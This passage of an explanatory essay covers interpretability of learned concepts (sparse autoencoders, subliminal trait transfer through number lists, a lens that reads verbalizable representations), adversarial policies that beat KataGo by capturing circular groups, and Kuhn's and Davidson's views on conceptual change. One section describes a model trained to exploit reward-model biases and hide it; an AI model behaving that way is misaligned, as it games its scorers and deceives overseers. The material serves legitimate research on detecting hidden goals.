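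### Millions of features to label

With language models, the inputs are at least readable. The difficulty is that a large model may have millions of features, and somebody has to find and label them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions $f_i$ from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

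Each direction on the list is a candidate feature, $a_i$ is how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. To label a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active, and a person or another language model guesses what the passages have in common. The label is accurate to the extent that someone can predict from it alone where the feature will be active in new text.

The share of accurate labels depends on how strict the test is and which passages it includes. The 2023 OpenAI study *Language models can explain neurons in language models* provides a low figure for comparison. It labelled all 307,200 units it examined in GPT-2 XL, and a little over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Those labels were for single units. Labels for autoencoder features generally do much better, especially on the passages that activate a feature most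 strongly. They are less reliable for weak activations, so a label can fit the top examples very well and still miss much of what the feature responds to.

Autoencoders don't capture everything in a model's activations, so some of it has no feature to label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that they reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remainder, up to 35%, might contain rare features that only a larger autoencoder would find, features that aren't single directions, or noise.

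The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing nothing but the starting point. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features.

The training rule helps to explain why, because it rewards using fewer active features. Suppose a model represents "black" and "dog" as two directions, and its training text often mentions black dogs. An autoencoder with separate "black" and "dog" features needs both to be active for each of those passages. If it adds a "black dog" feature, it needs only that one. But its "black" feature then stays inactive for black dogs, so the label "black" is wrong in those cases. A longer list of features has room for more such combinations, and the random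 starting point affects which ones the autoencoder learns. The labelled feature then no longer matches the human concept, although the model itself might represent "black" just as people do.

A feature can get a good label even when the model hasn't learned the concept the label names. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on untrained language models can produce features whose labels score about as well as those from trained models. An untrained model has learned no concepts, so those labels must describe patterns in the text.

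An unlabelled feature may be a fragment of a familiar concept, a mixture of several, something that needs a description nobody has tried, as Othello-GPT's board features once needed "mine" and "yours", or a concept that people lack. To support the last possibility, researchers would need to find the feature with more than one tool and show that changing it has a consistent effect on the model's output that no combination of labelled features reproduces.

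### Addition by rotation

Some computations look alien only until somebody works them out. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same general type as language models to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12. People would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

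The network could do this with sums and products, thanks to a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

Here $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles for the two numbers. The network scored each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. If the angle made one turn over the 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and the ones next to it about 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. The network therefore used several rates of rotation at once. A wrong answer that nearly matched at one rate scored badly at others.

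*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a similar method in three medium-sized language models. The models represented each number below 100 as a point on a helix, with components that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The component that repeats every 10 numbers, for instance, encodes the last digit.

Few people would have guessed that a network adds numbers by rotation, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow the explanation. People already had the concepts and lacked only the hypothesis. "Addition by rotation" is now a good name for the method, so this is the mildest kind of mismatch. The mismatch also concerns only the network's method, not its task.

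### A love of cats passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, one language model picks up a trait from another through data in which people can see no trace of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how it works. An experimenter instructs one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and has it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, then trains on these numbers. Afterwards it sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, though there were no cats in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Another team found it in Gemma-3-4B.

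It is tempting to conclude that the numbers contain a cat pattern that people have no concept for. But Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass between models that started from different parameters. A short calculation shows why a shared start matters, for a teacher that acquired its trait through training rather than instructions. Let $\Delta$ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $J$ describe how a model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

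$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\, J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the training data are about. The calculation uses the same $J$ for both models, which makes sense only if they started out the same.

People can't read the trait off the numbers, but a different model can't pick it up from them either, so the numbers don't seem to contain a concept that a cleverer reader would recognise. They carry traces of one particular set of parameters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the effect depends on the training method as well as the model. The trait itself has an ordinary name. Reading the training data would not reveal the trait, but asking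 the student about its favourite animal might.

### What a model can put into words

A model might be able to describe its own unfamiliar features, but its reports aren't always accurate. When Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the 1.

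Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which of a model's representations it can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts so that each direction reflects a general tendency to produce the token, not the token's role in one sentence. About 25 of these directions were active at any moment, and together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

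They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part these directions capture, which is typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. In one test, the model was asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the small part with another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the other 93% or so did this in only 5% of trials.

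A representation can be outside what a model is ready to say and still match a human concept, so it does not follow that 93% of what a model represents is beyond human concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in its language, named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it was still using the fact that the text was Spanish, in a form that the swap had not changed. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when a question required the number of characters in a line. People have ordinary words for both the language of a passage and the number of characters in a line.

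Features outside this verbal part were mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping, such as parts of speech or positions in a line. Grammarians have names for many of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these low-level features to the brain's unnoticed control of posture and breathing. A physiologist can study and describe how a person keeps their balance, even though the person can't report it.

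The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and swapping number words often failed to change the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may do some arithmetic outside the verbal part, or may represent small numbers in directions that don't line up with the number words. The helix makes the second explanation plausible, although Kantamneni and Tegmark found it in other models.

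The most relevant test for goals used a model that developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never included them for a comparison model without the hidden aim. The lens is therefore a promising way to find a goal that nobody has thought to ask about. However, this goal was easier to detect because the developers had designed it in human terms. The lens can return only words from the model's vocabulary, so a goal with no name would appear, if at all, as a few words for similar things.

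## Go programs that misjudge circular groups

The strongest Go programs learn by playing against themselves instead of from human writing, so their concepts come from the rules, the network's design and their own games. One of these concepts matches a human concept in nearly every game but fails badly in the rest. Researchers discovered how severe the failures were by training a second program to look for weaknesses, without specifying any in advance.

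In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

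### A weak player that beats a strong one

An adversarial policy is a way of playing trained to beat a particular opponent by exploiting its errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such policies against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search uses these suggestions and estimates to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

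The attacker began as a network with random parameters and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, whereas a normal program assumes that its opponent plays as it does. It could run that network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. As the attacker improved, it faced stronger opponents, starting with early versions of KataGo and ending with the latest version using a lot of search.

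The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second attacker against the patched program. This attacker makes a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds and captures the ring.

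The second attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, a level at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7% of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

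The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. On a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and ranked at about the level of a beginner.

People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. So the weakness doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

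In games it lost this way, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. By then KataGo had missed chances to save its stones that, according to the team's expert, even someone who had played for a few months might have found.

### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to find where the misjudgement arises. They swapped the colour of one stone or of two neighbouring stones, or moved one stone by one point, so that a ring was closed in one position and open in the other. In a pair they built by hand, the change did not affect the score, the best moves or any liberty count, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

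Layer 25 of the network responded similarly to the closed and open rings. In layer 26, two or three channels differed between them across the whole board. (A channel is a set of activations, one for each point on the board.) The same channels stood out when the researchers compared two versions of KataGo on a ring position, one of which had later trained on such positions. When the researchers changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the ring was already broken, the channels showed no such difference.

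The comparison shows that KataGo's evaluation responds to whether a ring is closed even when this makes no difference to the game, but not what the channels compute. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels, though they caution that the problem may begin before layer 26, because larger differences between the versions appear from about layer 21. Changing Othello-GPT's board representation changed the moves it predicted, and a similar experiment here would show whether the channels cause the error or only accompany it.

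### Two ways to count liberties

David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks the network has learned a different concept of liberties. The human concept is the number of distinct empty points next to a group. If $E(s)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $s$, a group $G$ has

$$L(G) = \Big|\bigcup_{s \in G} E(s)\Big|$$

liberties. The union counts each empty point once, however many stones it touches.

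The second concept is a running sum that passes from stone to stone. It would suit a convolutional network, the type KataGo used, where each layer updates a point mainly from its immediate neighbours. Information crosses the board in many small steps, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. Each stone could tell the next one how many liberties it has heard about so far, plus its own:

$$m_{s \to t} = |E(s)| + \sum_{u \ne t} m_{u \to s}$$

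Here $m_{s \to t}$ is the message from stone $s$ to its neighbour $t$, and $u$ ranges over the other stones of the group that touch $s$. (Wu includes a correction for empty points that touch several stones, which the examples below don't need.)

In a row of three stones with 1, 0 and 2 liberties, the third stone sends 2 to the second, which adds nothing and sends 2 to the first. The first adds its own 1 and gets the correct total, 3. The same method works on any group that branches without closing on itself, because every message starts at the end of a branch and never returns to a stone it has already passed through.

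A ring has no end, so messages passed around it in one direction keep adding the same liberties to the sum. If 12 stones form a ring with 3 liberties in all, the sum is 3 after one lap, 6 after two laps, and $3k$ after $k$ laps. If each layer passed the messages on by one stone, a network of 40 layers would have time for three full laps.

An error of this size can lose a game. Suppose the stones around the ring also have 3 liberties, the two sides share none, and the ring's owner is to move. Each side needs three moves to capture the other, so the owner wins the race by starting now. A program that counts 6 liberties for the ring may play elsewhere first, since 6 liberties would leave enough time to do so. It would then lose the race by one move, and the opponent would capture the ring.

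This example simplifies what happens in KataGo. Wang and colleagues mention that KataGo receives liberty counts from a separate hand-written routine, so its network shouldn't need to calculate that a ring has 3 liberties. The sum that goes wrong may instead be a count of eyes or some looser estimate of a group's safety. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, allows for this when he describes a network that walks along a group "counting eyes and/or liberties" and never reaches a dead end.

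Several facts fit Wu's account. The misjudgement often disappears when someone opens the ring, even if the stones inside it remain surrounded. Small rings around a single eye cause no trouble, and they are so common that training should teach the network to handle them. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Even when one occurs, it may be safe for other reasons, in which case the network still judges it correctly despite the wrong sum.

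Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this explanation is roughly right, or at least that rare data and the network's local design are the main reason for the problem. He also said he had no explicit evidence that the network had learned the running sum. The tests with open and closed rings show where the running sum and the human concept differ, but other ring-sensitive concepts would differ from the human one in the same places.

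Whether the human concept or the running sum is simpler depends on the vocabulary, as with green and grue. The human concept is shorter when described in terms of sets, but the running sum is shorter in terms of local messages, because a correct count has to keep track of which points it has already included. Programmers know the running sum as a bug, since code that follows links without recording where it has been works on branching structures but fails on loops. So people already have both concepts, and if Wu is right, the mismatch arises because KataGo and its users divide things differently.

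### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's official training began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of its practice games, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that used a moderate amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. The further training also lowered its win rate against the old KataGo from 97% to 56%, so the two versions seem to misjudge somewhat different rings.

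Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which had been running for much longer by then. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program they built around a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

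| Program attacked | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
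| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table except the gift attack capture a circular group. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids it.

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker in the series as long as it used some search, and the separate attacker nearly stopped winning at 4,096 visits. But each program remained vulnerable to rings of a new size or shape, or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally well. The programs seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general.

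The vision transformer is a more direct test of Wu's account, since he had partly blamed the convolutional design. The new program won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. The team estimated that it was about as strong as the best professionals at 32,768 visits. Yet at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it and loses to amateurs. After further training, the attacker won most games even at 65,536 visits, and the team's Go expert also beat the program with a ring.

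The transformer's failure rules out convolution as the only cause. Wu had written before the test that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The other half of his explanation, that programs meet few dangerous rings in training, could still hold, because the same is true of a transformer that learns from its own games. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program's opponent has the same blind spots, so neither side exploits the other's mistakes.

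The network's design may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that ring attacks succeeded significantly less often against it. Tseng and colleagues call this network more robust but still vulnerable.

KataGo's first official version to support transformers was released on 29 July 2026, and the first transformers joined its public training run on 25 August. KataGo (2026) describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. Greater strength is little evidence that they judge circular groups correctly, because the KataGo that lost to the original attacker was already far stronger than any human. Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". If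 the training run still includes positions with circular groups, the new transformers have an advantage over the one Tseng and colleagues built. Testing them against newly trained attackers would show whether that advantage is enough.

### A failed abstraction or a near miss

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains the result, readers disagreed about what the attack means for the natural abstractions hypothesis. One called it a big strike against the hypothesis. If learners tend to converge on natural abstractions, a network that gets close to the concept of a liberty should end up with exactly that concept. KataGo apparently learned only something close to it, even though Go's very simple rules should have made it easy to match the human concept.

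Another reader agreed that the result weakens the hypothesis but thought that KataGo had almost learned the natural abstraction. On this view, training methods that make networks more robust should bring their concepts closer to that abstraction. A third reader took the post to mean that KataGo had a flawed version of a different human concept, that groups with two eyes are safe. Wu's explanation was that a network learning Go can form either of two simple concepts and has almost no data to distinguish them, so a small difference in how easily it learns each one can determine which it learns.

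The later defences are a fair test of the near-miss view, and so far they count against it. Nine rounds of attack and defence should have been enough to correct a concept that was only slightly wrong, but the programs mostly improved on the rings they had practised on and still misjudged new ones. Much more training might produce the general concept, since the defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack.

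These misjudgments count against only one part of the convergent abstraction hypothesis. Wu gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had trained independently, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The programs had therefore converged, as the hypothesis says learners should, but on something that differs from the human concept. This contradicts the claim that the summaries learners share will be the ones people use. All these programs were trained in much the same way, so the hypothesis would predict that they share a concept.

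Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents still hold, because they allow small average errors and these two concepts disagree in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand. But anyone who knows about the disagreement can cause it in almost every game.

### The goal was still to win

KataGo's concept of a safe group was unfamiliar, at least in its details, but its goal was familiar. Training rewarded winning, and the hypothesis that KataGo steers towards winning predicts nearly everything it does. A rival hypothesis is that KataGo steers towards positions with groups its network rates as safe, whether or not they are. The two hypotheses predict the same moves in ordinary games but different moves when a circular group is in danger.

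The evidence favours the view that KataGo's goal is to win, not to keep rings for their own sake. Its search follows the real rules, which remove a captured ring from the board. Once the search finds the capture, KataGo's estimate of its chances drops sharply, whereas a program that valued the ring for its own sake would have no reason to change its estimate. Wang and colleagues also took ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them, so more search corrected a mistaken belief about how to win. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, kept running to the right even with the coin in plain view.

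In five other positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a search of a billion visits, again because it failed to predict the capture.

A goal could contain the same error if the system had no search or rulebook to correct it. A program rewarded in training for keeping its groups safe might learn to aim for whatever its network rates as safe. "It keeps its groups safe" would describe the program well in almost every game. But if the network overrated the safety of circular groups, the program would go out of its way to keep building them, however often it lost them. KataGo isn't an example of this, but it shows that training can produce a concept with this kind of error in a very capable system.

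People could describe the problem before the attack. Wu had tested other programs on ring positions a couple of years earlier and found that the programs failed, and Go players have long used the name "two-headed dragon" for a kind of ring that survives in an unusual way. Wang and colleagues did not know about this weakness when they trained their attacker. As far as they know, nobody had exploited it in KataGo's roughly three years of public use. Once they had the attacker's games, an expert could describe the pattern and Wu could suggest a cause.

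The attacker therefore found the disputed cases before the researchers had a hypothesis about them, which elimination can't do. This worked because a lost game is an unmistakable sign of an error. A search for unfamiliar goals would need a comparable signal, such as a clear difference between what an agent does and what the current goal hypothesis predicts.

In this case the human concept was better. Under the rules of Go, a group is captured when its last adjacent empty point is filled, so the rules determine which count of those points is right. A beginner who knows the rules can correct a program that beats professionals. A program can also have the better concept, as when grandmasters learn chess concepts from one. But when the disputed concept defines a system's goal, no set of rules makes the human version correct. The system will act on its own version, so people who want to predict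 its behavior have to learn that version.

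## Conceptual change in science as a precedent

Historians of science also have to learn concepts that differ from their own. They read work by capable people who categorized the world differently, and they can't follow it until they learn to categorize the world the same way. Their experience is some evidence about whether people can name a concept they don't yet have.

### Kinds that cut across each other

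As a graduate student in the 1940s, Thomas Kuhn kept finding passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he read a few central words with different meanings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. For example, the word translated as "motion" also covered growth and other changes that we wouldn't call motion.

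In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn calls two theories incommensurable if no common language can fully express both. He took the word from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both.

Kuhn's original version, from 1962, was much broader. It also covered disagreements about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and the claim that rival scientists work in different worlds. By 1983 he was claiming only that a small group of terms, usually defined through one another, resists translation while the rest keep their meanings. *In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey 1990) relies on this narrower claim. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) finds little in common between the early and late versions, while McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local all along.

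The late version concerns words for kinds of thing, such as "gold" or "dog". Kuhn held that within one theory, two kinds can share members only if one kind contains the other. Dogs are also mammals, but nothing is both a dog and a cat. Combining kinds from different theories can break this rule. Ptolemy and Copernicus both counted Mars as a planet, but Ptolemy also counted the sun and not the earth, while Copernicus did the reverse. Neither astronomer can add the other's "planet" to his own kinds, because shared members such as Mars would fall under conflicting laws. "Planets orbit the sun" doesn't make sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, since it would have the sun orbiting itself.

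Even so, a Copernican can describe Ptolemy's planets fairly well as "the bodies that move against the background of the stars, seen from earth". The phrase leaves out the idea that these bodies form a natural group and obey the same laws, but it would be enough to predict which bodies a Ptolemaic astronomer would call planets. A concept can therefore be untranslatable in Kuhn's sense and still have a short description that picks out the right things.

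### What Priestley had in his jar

The best-studied case is phlogiston, which many eighteenth-century chemists thought was a substance in everything that burns. Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* sets out how the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory explain the same events, such as a metal turning into a powdery substance, called a calx, when heated in air.

| Event | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
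|---|---|---|
| Wood burns | It releases phlogiston into the air | It combines with oxygen from the air |
| A flame in a closed jar goes out | The air can hold no more phlogiston | The oxygen runs out |
| A metal turns into its calx | It loses phlogiston | It gains oxygen |
| Calx turns back into metal | It gains phlogiston | It loses oxygen |

The table suggests an easy translation. If metal is calx plus phlogiston, and calx is metal plus oxygen, then

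$$\text{phlogiston} = \text{metal} - \text{calx} = -\,\text{oxygen}$$

The rule would translate "releases phlogiston" as "takes up oxygen", which works for every row. Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, also find substantial structural continuity between the two theories. But phlogiston was supposed to be a substance, and Joseph Priestley, one of the theory's leading defenders, later identified it with the gas we call hydrogen. Chemists can collect hydrogen but not an absence of oxygen, so the rule fails when they discuss what phlogiston is rather than where it goes.

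Priestley also gave the theory its hardest term to translate, "dephlogisticated air". He heated the red calx of mercury and got mercury and a new gas, in which things burned unusually well. On his theory, calx needs phlogiston to become metal, so the calx must have taken some from the air. The gas was therefore air without its phlogiston, and things burned well in it because it could absorb more phlogiston. Lavoisier, who had learned from Priestley how to make the gas, called it oxygen.

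It is tempting to treat the two names as synonyms, but replacing one with the other gives mixed results.

| What a phlogiston chemist might write | Result of writing "oxygen" instead |
|---|---|
| "I breathed dephlogisticated air and felt well." | A true report of what happened |
| "Dephlogisticated air is what remains when air loses its phlogiston." | A definition becomes a false statement about oxygen |
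| "The gas from the red calx is dephlogisticated air." | A true statement that leaves out Priestley's explanation of the gas |

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's solution is to translate each use separately. Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" was linked both to the gas in his vessels, which he could point to, and to the description "air without its phlogiston". He was referring to oxygen when he reported breathing the gas, but to nothing when he used the term purely as his theory defined it, because there is no phlogiston to remove. An interpreter decides which link applies by asking what would best explain why Priestley wrote that sentence. His opponents could do this quite easily, because he had said why he thought the gas fitted the description.

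Sankey objects that splitting Priestley's term in two isn't translation. English "bank" can become *rive* or *banque* in French because it has two unrelated meanings, and English speakers know that. Priestley used one term because he thought the gas in the jar was the same substance as the gas in his theory. A translation that uses two terms leaves out that claim. By Sankey's criterion, a translation needs a term with all the same links to the world, and no oxygen chemist could accept such a term.

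Each seems right about a different task. Kitcher's method is enough to work out what Priestley was referring to in each sentence, and so which of his reports were true. But it doesn't predict what he would call the next gas he discovered, because that depends on his theory, including the part the translator has removed.

A network feature that responded to both the coin and the wall in CoinRun would raise the same problem. An observer could translate it as "coin" on one occasion and "wall" on another, correctly identifying what activated it each time, and still be unable to predict where the agent would go next.

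### Learning a language instead of translating it

Kuhn thought historians could understand old theories completely but often could not translate them in the narrow sense, which requires a manual that specifies which words to substitute for which and never turns a truth into a falsehood. Quine had argued that many conflicting manuals would fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, whereas Kuhn thought that often none would. Instead of translating, a historian can learn the old language as a child would and become bilingual, keeping the two vocabularies apart.

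Kuhn uses the teaching of Newtonian mechanics to show how this works. Teachers rely very little on definitions. Students already have words for objects, places and speeds. Teachers show them cases where a force acts and cases where none does, and state laws that contain the new words. A child, like an Aristotelian, thinks that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it going and that a falling stone or spinning top does not. For a Newtonian, a force acts in all three cases, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Kuhn still remembered the block of ice sliding on glass that helped him see this.

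Students also have to learn several words together. "Force equals mass times acceleration" describes how moving bodies behave, but it also helps students learn what "mass" means. They don't all need the same examples. Kuhn compares them to people whose maps of the United States use different coordinates but who all find Chicago in the same place.

Historians have no one to teach them how past scientists used their words, so they look for passages that make no sense. Kuhn treats such passages as signs that the reader has misunderstood a word, and as clues to which word. For instance, he argues that before 1907 the "energy element" in Max Planck's early papers on radiation was only a mental division of a continuous range of energy, although it looks like an indivisible packet.

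The method depends on finding a passage that looks wrong, so it works less well for concepts that nearly agree with ours.

### Davidson's argument against alien schemes

Donald Davidson thought the idea of a wholly foreign set of concepts made no sense. His argument, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), runs roughly as follows:

1. People who speak intertranslatable languages share a conceptual scheme, so a wholly different scheme would need a language that we couldn't translate at all.
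2. To call it a language anyway, we need some mark of a language other than translation. The usual proposals are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
3. Organising something means arranging the things in it, as when someone tidies a closet. To say that another language arranges things differently, we must already have picked out many of the same things, and that takes a good deal of successful translation.
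4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. A foreign scheme would therefore be one that is largely true but untranslatable.
5. We have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. A theory of truth for German has to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that sentence is a translation of the first.
6. So we can't make sense of a scheme that is true but wholly untranslatable.

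Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch (a type of sailing boat) and admires the "yawl" (a similar type), the friend probably uses the word differently from us rather than mistaking one boat for the other. We choose that reading because it makes the friend's beliefs more sensible. Davidson thinks all interpretation works this way, and that we have to assume other people are right about most things before we can understand them. When some disagreement remains, we have no general principle for deciding whether it is a difference of concepts or of beliefs.

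Sankey replies that Kuhn never needed translation to fail completely. Chemists who disagreed about phlogiston shared a whole language for jars, flames and weights, and only a cluster of terms failed to translate. Davidson himself says that we can be clear about such breakdowns when they are local. Davidson also teases Kuhn for describing old science in modern English. But modern English has in effect borrowed the word "phlogiston" and explained it, so it can discuss both vocabularies even if neither can express the other.

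Another reply is that understanding doesn't require translation. If it did, nobody could learn a first language, because there would be nothing to translate it into. This also weakens the step about truth, because someone who has learned a foreign language directly can know when its sentences are true even if their own language has no equivalent for some of them.

Translation also isn't the only sign that something is a language. People recognise a code before they break it, and archaeologists recognise dead languages they can't read. Sankey adds that lacking a test for a wholly untranslatable language wouldn't show that none exists.

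*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) makes a different objection. It uses counterexamples from Davidson's own work to argue that the absence of untranslatable languages wouldn't rule out alternative schemes.

Davidson's argument is about speakers, and a network can have a goal without being a speaker, but his point about partial failure is harder to dismiss. KataGo may have a different concept of liberties from ours, or it may have our concept and miscount when stones form a ring. If Davidson is right, there may be no fact about which description is correct. But anyone who knows exactly which rings KataGo misjudges can predict its moves under either description.

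### Can anyone learn a really new concept?

Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never give people a concept their old ones couldn't express. Suppose someone is learning what "glorp" means from examples. They guess that a glorp is anything red and round, and check the guess against more examples. They can succeed only if one of their guesses is right, and they make all their guesses out of concepts they already have. So if they succeed, they could already express the concept and have learned only a word for it.

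For the same reason, an unlisted goal can't be found by elimination. Fodor concluded that people are born with every concept they don't build out of others. Carey (2014) calls the extreme version "Mad Dog Nativism", which holds that a concept is innate if its word can't be divided into smaller meaningful parts, as with "dog".

Susan Carey, a psychologist who studies how children develop concepts, thinks Fodor is wrong. In *The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), she asks how people could have created concepts such as "electron" or "infinity". In her view, babies start with rich concepts, but people can later develop concepts that those early ones cannot express. One way they do this is bootstrapping, in which they first learn how new symbols relate to one another and only later learn what the symbols mean.

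Counting is her best-known example. Toddlers can recite "one, two, three, four" as a rhyme before the words mean much to them. If asked for one toy, they hand over one, but if asked for any other number, they grab a handful. Some months later they get "two" right, and later still "three". They can keep track of a few objects at once and can tell roughly which of two piles is larger, but neither ability gives them a concept of exactly seven. Then they notice that each word in the rhyme stands for one more object than the word before it, and from this they can work out what "seven" means.

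Kuhn's physics students do something similar when they learn Newton's second law before they fully understand "mass". They learn from the law how the unfamiliar word relates to other terms, and experiments gradually give it a meaning.

The philosopher Georges Rey disputed in 2014 that bootstrapping answers Fodor. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think that bootstrapping is more than one process and that people can learn such concepts through other processes too.

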